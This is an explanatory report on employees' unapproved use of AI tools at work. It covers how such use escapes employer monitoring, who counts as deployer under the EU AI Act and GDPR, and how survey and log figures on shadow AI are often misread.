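# Employees' unapproved use of AI at work: what it means for monitoring, adoption estimates and severe risk

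## How AI enters a workplace without a decision to deploy it

Shadow AI is the use of AI tools for work without the employer's approval. Most cases look ordinary. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 managers and executives at 27 Australian operators of energy, water and communications services. Interviewees described staff who drafted reports in ChatGPT, looked up regulations with a chatbot or got help with code from Claude. Tools like these run on a model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to produce text, code or other output on request. The model usually runs on the computers of a provider, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and the worker reaches it over the internet through an account.

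Employers, statisticians and regulators often learn about AI at work from records of a decision to deploy it, such as purchases, risk assessments and register entries. A worker who opens a chatbot in a browser tab creates none of these records. How much that matters depends on what the usual deployment process does and how much of it a worker can skip.

### The ordinary route, and the way around it

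An organisation normally buys new software through a procurement office, has security staff examine it, signs a contract with the supplier, enters the software in an inventory and logs its use. *Asset management*, 2021 guidance from the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends that organisations register a device or service before its first use, or at the latest during it. They can enforce this technically, for example by withholding the digital certificate a machine needs to reach other systems until someone has registered it. The guidance also recommends comparing purchase records with the inventory and searching network logs for unlisted devices and services.

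*Shadow IT and the CIO dilemma*, a 2015 post by the network equipment maker Cisco, lists the work a single cloud service requires, including checks on encryption and log-in standards, connection to the company network and dealings with the vendor. Cisco put the true cost of such a service at four to eight times the provider's price. Cisco had a competing product to sell, but the tasks it lists are ordinary and help explain why approval is slow.

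Suppose a planner at a water company has to summarise a long regulatory submission by the afternoon. She opens a free chatbot account, which leaves no record with procurement. The NCSC gives free cloud services as its example of what purchase records can miss. A paid account is almost as easy to get. As one of the Australian interviewees said, "It's so easy right now to procure a licence". She installs nothing and her browser is already approved, so nothing prompts a security review.

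An employee who opens a personal AI account enters into a contract of sorts by accepting the provider's consumer terms, and her employer has no control over the account's settings. A company account may give access to the same model, but the employer decides who can log in, can usually set how long the provider keeps conversations, and can negotiate over whether the provider may train on them. ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* quotes a September 2026 warning from the NCSC that, without specific privacy controls, a consumer service might store work information, retain it or use it to improve the product.

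The inventory also misses her use of the chatbot, because inventory tools scan endpoints, meaning laptops and other devices used for work, for installed products, and a website is not one. If she works on the company laptop, the network log may show a connection to the chatbot, and data loss prevention (DLP) software, which flags or stops sensitive data on its way out of the organisation's systems, may raise an alert when she uploads the file. Neither covers her own phone on a mobile connection. Getting the text onto the phone is not hard, since, as one interviewee remarked, people can always photograph their screen. The provider then has a record of the conversation, but the employer has no way to open it.

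Some tools can access more than the text a worker pastes in. An OAuth grant lets an outside application act on a user's account without the user sharing their password. Once the worker clicks "allow", the application can read a mailbox or a shared folder, often until someone remembers to revoke the permission.

AI can also arrive without the worker choosing it. Several of the Australian interviewees complained that vendors were switching on AI features in products the organisation already used. The purchase record, contract and inventory entry for such a product describe it as it was before the update. Others mentioned administrators who could install whatever they liked, and staff who combined approved software and approved data in ways nobody had assessed. Calling all of these cases "unapproved" hides some differences between them, which the next section explains.

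### From office computers to agents

Employees were bypassing IT departments long before chatbots existed. In late 1981, BankAmerica employees began buying personal computers, which had no line in the data-processing budget, and charging them as office supplies. The purchasing department noticed in the summer of 1982, when the bills from one computer shop grew unusually large. The bank then set aside money for small computers and chose a standard model. By early 1983, all its executives reportedly had one.

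Spreadsheets and home-made databases followed, and then online services, which needed no hardware and sometimes no payment. All of these came to be called "shadow IT". The NCSC's *Shadow IT* (2023) defines it as unknown assets that people use for business purposes inside an organisation, including work files in an employee's personal cloud storage. The NCSC considers shadow IT rarely malicious, and people usually turn to it because they can't finish a task with the official tools.

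*Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 107 scholarly works. The two most common motives for shadow IT, each found in 41% of the works, were shortcomings of the official systems and a poor fit between the IT department and the rest of the business. Slow IT departments and technology that had become easier to obtain each came up in 21%. Productivity gains and security risks were each among the outcomes in a third of the works.

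Klotz and colleagues also write that chief information officers (CIOs), the executives in charge of IT, vastly underestimate how much shadow IT their companies have. This is a remark in the review's introduction, though people now quote it as a conclusion of the review, as Canale and Soulis (2026) do in *Detecting Shadow AI*. It rests on an August 2015 news story, which TechCentral.ie also ran as *CIOs vastly underestimate extent of shadow IT* (2015). According to Cisco figures in the story, IT departments at large companies had guessed that they used 51 cloud services on average, but Cisco counted 730.

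That gap is striking, but Cisco was selling an assessment to close it, and the companies were its own customers. When Cisco later published a still larger count (1,120 services, against an estimate of 91), CIO Dive reported that an analyst at the research firm Forrester had much lower estimates, though many analysts agreed that few companies knew the size of the problem. CIOs probably guessed too low, but no particular multiple seems reliable. A count of services also doesn't measure how much work passed through each one. And Cisco got its 730 from traffic on the customers' own networks, so anyone with the right software could have found these services, even though the IT departments didn't know about them.

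Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the tools employees used without approval mostly stored files, moved them or did one particular job. A chatbot could work with almost any text. Thomson Reuters distinguishes AI tools from earlier shadow IT because they generate content, draw inferences and shape decisions, often with no record of how. Employers were slow to respond. One Australian interviewee recalled that staff were already using ChatGPT when the policies came, and that "the inertia of that has continued". Another worked in five-year planning cycles. *Managing unsanctioned IT*, from New Zealand's NCSC, also attributes shadow IT in general to delay, since people find their own tools when a request for a new one takes too long. The British NCSC expects employees to keep adopting new services faster than organisations can assess them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns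 Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*.

The newest arrivals are agents, software in which a model repeatedly chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a command line or a browser. While a chatbot can answer a question about a file, an agent can also open the file, change it and send it on, with whatever rights its user has. Canale and Soulis point out that a homemade agent can be a script of a few dozen lines, with no installer for an inventory tool to find. It need not contact a provider either, because anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it on a sufficiently powerful laptop, leaving no outside traffic to log.

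In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from five countries jointly advised organisations to establish "ongoing visibility and assurance" over their AI agents (*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026). According to TechInformed, the recommended measures include lists of approved tools and human-readable logs. An organisation can do these things only for agents it knows about.

### The argument in four premises

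People who worry about shadow AI often move quickly from "staff use chatbots without asking" to "nobody knows what AI is doing in the economy", and sometimes on to "a catastrophe could start this way". Laid out in steps, the reasoning is this:

1. Workers take up AI models before their employers have working rules for them.
2. A large part of this use escapes the notice of everyone responsible for it.
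3. Monitoring of AI deployment and estimates of AI adoption therefore miss it.
4. What they miss includes use that could lead to severe harm.

Someone can accept the first three claims and reject the last, which would leave a problem for statisticians and security departments but little risk of catastrophe.

"Working rules" in premise 1 must mean rules that staff know and that cover the tool they are using. A document on the intranet may not be enough. Klotz and colleagues cite a study in which 80% of the employees who broke IT standards did not know they were breaking them. Employers that had working rules before their staff began using AI would be evidence against the premise. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found one, an operator that blocked unapproved AI tools early and reported no shadow use. All 27 operators blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek after government advice, so employers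 can act on a particular tool when prompted. The premise would also be weaker if most workers first used a tool their employer gave them. It could also have been true in 2023 but be out of date now, unless staff take up each new kind of tool before working rules cover it.

Testing premise 2 means looking for unapproved use that was nevertheless seen, and there is some. One Australian operator counted more than 1,300 data loss prevention (DLP) alerts in a month, and another saw in its logs that staff were uploading huge volumes of documents to ChatGPT. But Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed senior people, who could describe only what had reached them, and several of these feared that a ban would push staff onto personal phones. Such interviews can't show how much use went unseen. A better test would compare workers' anonymous reports with logs from the same employer. An AI provider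 may also examine conversations on its service for signs of misuse, and if it does so for personal accounts as well as company ones, use that the employer misses is not entirely unobserved.

The "therefore" in premise 3 holds only if the monitoring and the statistics depend on what employers know. That is true of a survey that asks managers whether their firm uses AI, but not of a confidential survey of workers or a provider's count of active accounts. The premise would be doubtful if figures from employers and workers roughly agreed once they measured the same thing. It would also fail, at least for the share of firms that use AI, if most hidden users worked at firms already counted as users, because such a firm adds one to the total whether ten or a thousand of its employees use a chatbot.

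Premise 4 is about large-scale harm that depends on what the most capable models can do. A leaked spreadsheet can be expensive without causing harm on that scale. The premise looks weak if nearly all hidden use is drafting and summarising, and the Australian interviews give some support to this. Participants knew of no unapproved agents or major incidents, and some said that only a few well-trained people could reach the most sensitive systems. The premise would be weaker still if providers' safeguards worked equally well on every account, or if someone intending harm could do just as much from home. Its defenders therefore need to show that the workplace adds something, and the most obvious candidate is access. The NCSC warned in September that an attacker who exploits a flaw in an employee's agent could gain the data, services and privileges that the agent legitimately held.

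## What counts as deployment: unapproved, undisclosed and unmonitored use

The four premises concern different facts about a worker's use of AI. Approval concerns whether employers had rules in time, and monitoring concerns whether anyone responsible noticed the use. A survey that asks managers about AI in their firm can also miss use that workers don't disclose, including use that breaks no rule.

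Use is unapproved if the employer's rules do not permit the tool, account or feature, or if the employer has never assessed it. It is undisclosed if the worker does not reveal it to managers, colleagues or clients. It is unmonitored if nobody able to act on it, whether employer, provider or regulator, sees a record of it. Shadow AI is unapproved use, whether or not it is also undisclosed or unmonitored.

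AI use can be approved, disclosed or monitored in some respects and not others. An employer may allow a chatbot for public documents but not for customer files, or allow the company account but not a personal one. A worker may tell a colleague about the use but not the client. Use counts as monitored only if somebody sees the record, so an automatic alert that reaches a security analyst counts, but a log that nobody opens does not. The people who see the record also differ in what they can do about it. A provider can suspend an account, but it normally does not know that the account holder's employer bans the service.

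All eight combinations can occur in an ordinary office. In the table, "disclosed" means that the worker has told her manager.

| Approved? | Disclosed? | Monitored? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | An analyst tells her manager that she summarised a report with the company chatbot, and security staff review its logs. |
| Yes | Yes | No | With his manager's agreement, an engineer runs an approved open-weight model on a laptop that keeps no logs. |
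| Yes | No | Yes | An accountant drafts a memo in the company chatbot, whose logs the IT department reviews, and lets his manager think he wrote it alone. |
| Yes | No | No | A translator uses an approved offline translation model that keeps no logs, and never mentions it. |
| No | Yes | Yes | A designer tells her manager about her personal image-generator account. Security staff see the traffic and let it pass. |
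| No | Yes | No | A salesman shows his manager a pitch that an open-weight model wrote on his home computer. |
| No | No | Yes | A planner quietly pastes a document into a free chatbot, and a DLP alert reaches the security team. |
| No | No | No | A clerk writes up minutes with an open-weight model on her own computer and tells nobody. |

The unmonitored examples all involve a model that runs on the worker's own machine. Use of an online chatbot is fully unmonitored only if the provider doesn't look at its records either. Use that no one can see is therefore probably much rarer than use that the employer can't see, and evidence that an employer can't see some use doesn't show that no one can.

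### Cases at the edges

A vendor may add an AI assistant to document software that the employer approved two years ago, and turn it on for every customer. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues class this as a separate security problem, "unassessed capability expansion". The feature is unapproved because the employer assessed the product without it. If the approval expressly covered future updates, the feature is approved, even if that approval was unwise. Disclosure hardly applies, because the worker may not know that a model wrote the summary at the top of her document. If she doesn't know, she isn't hiding anything, and she wouldn't report it in an anonymous survey either.

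Use that a manager knows about and tolerates is disclosed, but it may still be unapproved. The Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* describes a Cybernews survey in which more than half of workers using AI tools their company hadn't approved said their manager knew and approved. Suppose a sales director knows that her team uses a banned chatbot and lets it continue because the proposals arrive on time. The use is unapproved unless she has the power to make exceptions. If she does, her silence comes close to permission. She probably keeps no record, though, so the company loses what she knew when she changes jobs.

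Approved use can also be hidden from someone outside the company. A consultant might draft an analysis with his firm's licensed AI tool and let the client assume that he wrote every word. His employer has approved the tool and can read the logs, but the client doesn't know about it and may have a contract that forbids AI. EU law requires disclosure in some situations. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act's transparency duties cover systems that interact directly with people, deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest, among other things. An ordinary memo to one client probably falls outside these categories, so the consultant's duty to disclose would depend on the contract.

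If the planner uses AI to write her summary on her own phone, at home on a Sunday evening, neither the place nor the device makes the use approved. If the company's rules mention only company devices, the use is unapproved because the company has never assessed it. Only the provider has a record, and the provider may not be able to tell that the text belongs to a water company or that she was doing work when she pasted it.

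### An official with permission

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend US government agencies and critical infrastructure against hackers. Four officials at its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), told Politico that CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025 (John Sakellariadis, *Trump’s acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files*, 27 January 2026). None of the files was classified, but the uploads set off multiple automated warnings meant to stop theft or accidental disclosure of government material.

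Gottumukkala asked the office of CISA's chief information officer for special access to ChatGPT soon after he joined the agency in May 2025, because DHS was blocking it for all its employees, according to Mediaite's *Trump’s Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files To ChatGPT*. After the warnings, DHS opened an internal review, and he went over the uploads with senior officials there. CISA confirmed that he had permission and described his use as "short-term and limited", but the account of the uploads and the warnings comes from the four officials.

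Senator Charles Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala on 5 February. He asked whether the report was accurate, why Gottumukkala had wanted the public version, what limits applied and how extensive the actual use had been. He also requested the uploaded documents and an unredacted copy of the review, and asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the files. He set a deadline of 19 February.

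A week after that deadline, DHS moved Gottumukkala to a post at its headquarters, and Nick Andersen, CISA's top cybersecurity official, became acting director, according to Axios's *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive called Gottumukkala "scandal-plagued" but also quoted a DHS official who praised his "remarkable job", so the transfer is poor evidence of what the review found.

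On these facts, the tool was approved, the office that granted access knew about it, and the monitoring raised alarms. Sensitive files still reached an outside company, which is the outcome people usually fear from shadow AI. Whether this was unapproved use depends on the terms of the exemption, which Grassley was asking for. If they allowed ChatGPT but not contracting documents, each upload was an unapproved use of an approved tool. If they set no limits on documents, the uploads complied with bad rules. Either way, employers who count only unapproved tools would miss the incident.

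### Who the deployer is when an employee acts alone

Many legal duties fall on whoever deployed an AI system. At CISA, an office decided to let one man use ChatGPT, but when a worker opens a free account on her own, her employer has made no such decision.

The EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, defines a deployer as a person or organisation "using an AI system under its authority", unless the system is used for a personal, non-professional activity. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this definition.

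Much therefore depends on the meaning of "authority", which the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain as taking responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how it is actually used. Where a company is the deployer, employees who act "within the procedures and under the control" of the company are not deployers themselves. The company also remains the deployer when contractors operate the system on its behalf and under its control.

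That passage doesn't settle whether an employee who acts outside the procedures becomes the deployer. The Commission gives a condition that is sufficient to keep employees from being deployers, but doesn't say that it is necessary. The guidelines are non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The exception for personal use doesn't cover the planner with the phone. It applies only to a "purely personal non-professional activity", and the Commission counts any involvement in a trade, profession or business as professional. The exception covers someone who uses a camera system to recognise faces at her own front door, but not someone who summarises a regulatory submission for her employer, even at home and on her own account. So if the water company is not the deployer, the planner probably is.

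### What a deployer has to do in late 2026

Some practices have been forbidden to every deployer since February 2025. One is using AI to infer emotions at work from biometric data such as faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. If a team leader runs recordings of staff calls through an outside app that scores how each person feels, that is illegal, and a ban on such use in the app's terms would be no defence. This could start the same way as shadow AI, when one person signs up for a free trial.

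The AI literacy duty in Article 4 applies to providers and deployers of every kind of AI system, but the July amendment weakened it. Providers and deployers originally had to take measures to ensure, to the best of their ability, "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. They now have to take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, without having to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The EU legislators said the stricter duty did not suit every type of organisation and was a burden on smaller firms in particular. They published the amendment on 24 July 2026. Regulators were due to begin enforcement days later, on 3 August, according to Ropes & Gray's *Five takeaways from the EU Commission's AI Literacy Q&As*.

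Even so, an intranet page is probably not the best way to comply. Before the change, the European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers* warned that just asking staff to read a system's instructions might be ineffective and insufficient.

The Act places much heavier duties on deployers of high-risk systems, which include those for sensitive purposes listed in an annex, such as recruitment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, sets out these duties. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it runs and report serious incidents. It must keep any system logs it controls for at least six months. An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace. Public bodies, and some private ones,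 must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using such a system and notify the regulator of the result.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The July amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws require an outside body to assess.

Once the obligations for high-risk systems apply, an employee acting alone could trigger them with a general chatbot. For example, a recruiter might paste forty CVs into one and ask for the best five. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. If the provider does clearly exclude them, the recruiter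 may have changed the system's intended purpose, and whoever does that can take on the obligations of a provider, which are heavier still. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that creates an agent to sift CVs. Human involvement does not affect the classification, so it would make no difference that the recruiter made the final choice.

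### When staff paste in personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still applies alongside the AI Act, and it is more definite on this question. Most of its duties fall on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process personal data (information about an identifiable person). For customer files, that is normally the company that holds them. In its guidelines on controllers and processors, the European Data Protection Board, a body of national regulators, presumes that employees who process personal data as part of an organisation's activities do so under that organisation's control. The exception is an employee who uses the data for their own purposes, such as a clerk who looks up a former partner's address.

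A claims handler who pastes a customer's complaint into a free chatbot to answer it faster is doing the company's work, so the company remains the controller of the data. With a company account, the provider would usually act as a "processor", which handles the data on the company's behalf under a contract that Article 28 of the GDPR requires. The handler's personal account comes with no such contract. If the consumer terms allow the provider to use the text for its own purposes, the handler has disclosed the complaint to another controller, and the company needs a legal basis for that disclosure. The data may also have left the EU, and the GDPR sets further conditions for such transfers. If the paste amounts to a data breach, the company may have to report it but not know that it happened.

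A company has a weak defence if it says it didn't know what its staff were doing with personal data. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a regulator can fine a company for an intentional or negligent infringement even if its management did not know about it. In *juris* (2024), a lawyer kept getting marketing letters after he had objected to them, and the company blamed an employee who had not followed instructions. The court held that a company can't escape a claim for damages merely by blaming someone acting under its authority. Companies must take steps to ensure that staff follow instructions on personal data, so one that had made a serious effort to do this would be in a better position than one that had only circulated a ban.

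The GDPR does not apply to text that contains no personal data. If the planner submits only pipe diameters and pressure readings, the company must rely on confidentiality clauses, trade secret law and any protection the AI Act provides.

### Two readings of "under its authority"

Depending on how broadly the AI Act is read, an organisation deploys either every AI system its staff use for its work or only those it has authorised.

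The narrow reading stays closer to the Commission's explanation, because it is hard for an organisation to take responsibility for a decision it has never heard of, or to assign someone to oversee a tool it doesn't know exists. *Employer AI literacy obligations under the EU AI Act*, the law firm Crowell & Moring's account of guidance from the AI Office (the Commission's AI department), also seems to allow this reading. It refers to organisations that permit staff to use consumer AI tools without being a "formal deployer" of them. This goes further than the narrow reading needs, since those staff have permission. It also fits awkwardly with Article 4, which binds only providers and deployers, so an organisation that was neither would have no literacy duty towards those staff.

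The broad reading fits the duties better. If the recruiter with the forty CVs is the only deployer, several duties apply to no one. The duty to inform workers falls on deployers "who are employers", and the literacy duty concerns a deployer's staff, but she employs no one. A city council must assess the effects on fundamental rights before it deploys a system to rank applicants, but a recruiter who works there is not a public body and would not have to. The applicants would lose these protections because the council had failed to notice its recruiter's use of the chatbot, which affects them in the same way whether or not the council knows.

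The two readings also make different parties liable. Under the broad one, the regulator pursues the employer, and the employer's ignorance mainly affects whether it was negligent and how large the fine should be. Under the narrow one, an individual on an ordinary salary could face duties written for organisations. Neither reading settles private claims. In many legal systems an employer answers for harm its employees cause in the course of their work, so a client who loses money on bad advice can often sue the firm under either reading of the AI Act.

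Under the narrow reading, an employer has an incentive not to look for unapproved tools. If it finds one, it has to stop the use or take responsibility for it, whereas an employer that never searches can say that it authorised nothing. An unenforced ban then provides easy legal cover, and an employer that approves a decent tool takes on duties that its less careful competitor avoids.

The broad reading removes most of the reward for not knowing about unapproved use, since the employer is responsible anyway and can reduce its exposure only by finding out. Some of the reward remains because of how the duties are worded. A deployer must report serious incidents that it has "identified", suspend a system when it has "reason to consider" that it presents a risk, and keep logs that are under its control, which the logs of a personal account are not. A company that investigates also creates written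 evidence of what it knew, which a regulator or claimant could later use against it if it did nothing.

A position between these two seems more workable than either. An organisation could count as taking responsibility for a tool once it knows, or plainly ought to know, that staff use it for their work and lets them continue. The sales director's banned chatbot would then be the company's deployment, and so would the vendor's new assistant once the company had noticed it and left it on. If an employee evaded a ban that the company really enforced, the company would not be responsible for her use. Employers would have less reason to avoid finding out what staff use, because "ought to know" covers those that do. However, this is an argument about how to read the Act, and the Commission's 2025 explanation of "authority" does not go that far.

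While the high-risk duties are on hold and the literacy duty is mild, the choice between the narrow and broad readings matters less, because the GDPR is the main constraint and usually makes the employer answer for its staff. From December 2027, much more will depend on who the deployer is. Regulators will learn about high-risk AI in workplaces partly from deployers' incident reports, impact assessments and, for public bodies, registrations. An employer can lawfully leave an employee's private chatbot out of all of these if the narrow reading is right. The omission is a breach if the broad reading is right, but an employer that doesn't know about the chatbot will still leave it out.

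## How much unapproved use there is, and how it is counted

Employers don't know about all the AI tools their workers use, so measuring unapproved use means surveying workers or checking logs from their computers. Published estimates range from about a quarter of workers to four fifths. In a 2025 survey for 1Password, which sells password managers, 27% of employees had used AI tools their company hadn't approved, according to Help Net Security's *Employees keep finding new ways around company access controls*. The high figure comes from a survey by UpGuard, another security vendor, reported in TechIntelPro's *UpGuard Report*.

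Differences in the questions and in the denominators of the percentages explain more of the gap than sponsorship does. Security vendors have an interest in large numbers, but a vendor paid for the lowest figure as well as the highest, so sponsorship can't explain all of it.

### What each survey asked

The largest of these surveys, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered 48,340 people in 47 countries, 32,352 of whom were working. A University of Melbourne team conducted it with funding from KPMG, which sells consulting rather than security software. 1Password (2025) surveyed office workers and compared five countries, where use of unapproved AI ranged only from 25% in the United States to 30% in Singapore. Cybernews, which publishes security news and product reviews, surveyed employed adults in the United States (reported by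 MarketingProfs).

| Survey | Sample | Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | Workers who use AI, from 32,352 workers in 47 countries | November 2024 to January 2025 | How often have you used AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines? | 44% at least rarely |
| Gillespie and colleagues | The same | The same | How often have you avoided revealing that you used AI? | 61% at least rarely |
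| 1Password | 5,200 desk-based knowledge workers | 2025 | Have you used AI tools your company has not approved? | 27% |
| Cybernews | 1,003 employed US adults | August 2025 | Do you use AI tools for work that your employer has not approved? | 59%, of whom 57% say their manager knows and supports it |

Two surveys from 2026 gave figures in between. BlackFog, which sells software to prevent data theft, reported 49% in January, and the computer maker Lenovo reported up to a third.

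The 44% is a share of people who use AI at work, but people who quote it usually leave that out. KPMG's *Shadow AI is already here* (2025), which presents it as a sign of "significant prevalence" of shadow AI, and Canale and Soulis both give it as a share of employees. In the survey, 27% of workers never used AI at work, so the figure is about 32% of all workers (0.73 × 0.44). 1Password's 27% is already a share of all employees, so the gap between the two surveys is five points rather than 17.

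The 44% includes people who answered "rarely". Without them, it falls to 31% of AI users, or about 23% of all workers. A journalist could therefore accurately report figures ranging from 23% to 44% from this one question, as long as they stated the base and the frequency of use.

A breach of policy doesn't necessarily involve an unapproved tool, either. A banker may break the rules by pasting a client list into the company's own chatbot. A designer who uses a free account breaks no rules if the firm has none. In the Melbourne survey, 34% of workers said their organisation had no policy or guidance on generative AI, and another 19% didn't know. If those organisations wrote policies, breaches would probably rise even if nobody changed what they did. This may partly explain why Gillespie and colleagues found more misuse among people whose employer had a policy (56%) or a ban (67%) than among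 those whose employer had neither (33%). Their measure of misuse covers uploads of company information as well as breaches of policy.

The Cybernews question is about tools, which is closer to the definition of shadow AI. But only 52% of respondents said their employer provided approved AI tools, according to the Journal of Accountancy. For many of the rest, almost any AI use would have involved an unapproved tool, even if nobody had objected to it.

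Most of the Cybernews users weren't hiding their AI use from their manager either. Besides the 57% whose manager supported it, 16% said their manager didn't care, according to *Shadow AI Is the Silent Data Risk Taking Over Workplaces*. That leaves 27% of the 59%, or about 16% of all workers, whose manager opposed it, didn't know about it or had an unknown opinion. So one of the highest figures for unapproved use includes rather little use that managers don't know about.

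The answers by rank also suggest that "unapproved" is used loosely. Among executives and senior managers, 93% used unapproved tools, compared with 62% of professionals, according to TechRadar's *Many workers are using unapproved AI tools at work*. In UpGuard's survey, 90% of security leaders did so. These are often the people who decide what the organisation approves, so when a chief executive, for example, uses a tool that never went through procurement, it isn't clear whose approval is missing. Some leaders surely do ignore their own rules. TechRadar's *Is shadow AI a threat to your business?* describes a BlackFog survey in which senior leaders were more likely than junior staff to put speed above privacy and security.

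Other surveys ask where the tool came from but not whether the employer approved it. According to IDC (2025), a market research firm, 39% of employees in Europe, the Middle East and Africa used free AI tools at work in April 2025, and 17% used tools they paid for themselves. Of the AI users in the Melbourne survey, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer, so some used both. These figures are a reasonable guide to how often an employer lacks control over the account, but they don't distinguish employers that forbid free tools from those that recommend them.

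A figure from 2024 that people still quote has the same problem. Microsoft and LinkedIn surveyed 31,000 people and reported that 78% of those who used AI at work brought their own tools. Three quarters of knowledge workers used AI, so the 78% amounts to about 59% of knowledge workers. That equals the Cybernews result, but the two figures measure different things. The 2024 figure also comes from an earlier stage of adoption and is now mostly of historical interest.

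The Melbourne survey is better evidence on undisclosed use. In it, 61% of AI users said they had at some point avoided revealing their use, and 44% said they had broken a policy, so at least 17% had hidden their use without, by their own account, ever breaking a policy. Evidently, people don't hide AI use only to avoid punishment for using the wrong tool. The question didn't specify whom they hid it from, so the 61% is consistent with the Cybernews survey, in which most respondents' managers knew.

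### Ninety per cent of companies

The best-known number on shadow AI is a share of companies. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported on a study by Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that works on AI agents. In the study, workers at more than 90% of companies were using personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks, while only 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions. A day later, Allwork.Space's *90% Of Workers Are Now Using Chatbots* (2025) misreported the figure as a share of workers. Even Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who criticized the study in detail, wrote in his summary that over 90% of staff used such tools, although he also gave the correct version.

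The difference is large because a company can be counted as having users when only a few of its workers use a chatbot. Suppose every worker has a 2.3% chance of using a personal account, independently of colleagues. The chance that a company with 100 workers has at least one user is then 1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. About nine in ten such companies would have users, even though only 2.3% of workers used a personal account. The real share of workers was surely much higher, since the study described regular use, often several times a day, but it can't be calculated from the number of companies.

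The study was also small, drawing on 52 interviews, a survey of 153 leaders and a review of public announcements. If the 90% rests on the interviews, it represents about 47 organisations, and even with a random sample the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. The sample wasn't random, and the researchers warned that organisations willing to discuss their difficulties with AI might differ from those that declined. They also asked interviewees whether they used tools like ChatGPT themselves, rather than how many of their colleagues did.

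Wiblin adds that all four authors were developing or selling the kind of agent technology that the study recommends. That is a good reason to distrust the study's more famous claim, that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail. It seems to matter less for the study's finding on unapproved use, because the authors had little to gain from popular chatbots and played down the chatbots' value to companies.

Taken at face value, the two percentages imply that at least half of companies had staff using personal accounts but no company subscription, since over 90% had staff using personal accounts and only 40% had subscriptions. This supports the premise that workers start using AI before their employers have organised anything, though a company without a subscription may still have rules, and may even have told its staff to use free accounts.

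### What the logs add

Logs don't depend on what people will admit. The largest public collection is in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which combines data from nearly a hundred contributors, covering November 2024 to October 2025. Verizon is a telecoms company that also sells security services. Some contributors supply records from data loss prevention (DLP) software on company computers.

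Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that 45% of employees regularly use AI on their corporate devices, up from 15% a year earlier. It counts anyone who accesses an AI platform at least once every 15 days, through any kind of account, "authorized or not". The share of users who reached AI services from corporate devices through non-corporate accounts fell from 72% to 67%.

Estimates of AI use depend on the threshold for counting someone as a user. In Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026), which uses data from the browser security company LayerX, 18% of users wrote AI prompts in a week, 30% in a month and 41% in a quarter. These figures differ only because LayerX counted over different lengths of time. Verizon's 45% is higher than the quarterly figure, although it covers only 15 days. The companies in the two datasets may differ, but Verizon also counted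 visits to AI sites, which is a weaker test than writing a prompt.

Verizon also recorded 858,440 events in which DLP software caught data on its way to AI tools. Source code was the most common type of data "by a large margin", followed by images and other structured data. Research or technical documentation accounted for 3.2% of the events. Verizon's wider chart of where employees sent data without malicious intent covers 4,280,149 events. If the smaller count is part of the larger one, about a fifth of those events involved AI tools. AI tools were the third most common destination, and their share was four times that of the year before.

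That is strong evidence that sensitive material reaches outside AI services. It doesn't show that most of what workers paste is code, because DLP software records only what it is set up to recognise, and an awkward email to a client may never match a rule. Event counts also don't show how many employees are involved. One programmer who sends the same file to a chatbot thirty times in an afternoon can produce thirty events, and several of Verizon's contributors have found that a small group of employees accounts for many of the violations.

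Verizon's figures are evidence against the premise that unapproved use escapes notice, because every upload they count was recorded by a system installed to look for it. The counts don't show whether anyone at the company then read the alert. The logs also don't cover personal phones, home computers, or companies that don't run such software.

### How 45% became a figure for shadow AI

Several outlets reported the 45% as the share of employees who use unapproved AI. In *Verizon DBIR*, Hackread wrote that the use of unapproved tools had tripled to 45% of the workforce. DeCarlo (2026), an industry analyst, wrote in *Verizon DBIR* that the share of employees "using shadow AI" rose from 15% to 45%.

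They may well have got this from the top of Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). It opens with a box of highlights stating that employee use of unapproved "shadow AI" has tripled to 45%. Further down, it correctly describes the 45% as employees who use AI tools frequently. Others got it right: eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) specified "approved or not", and Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) quoted Verizon's own wording.

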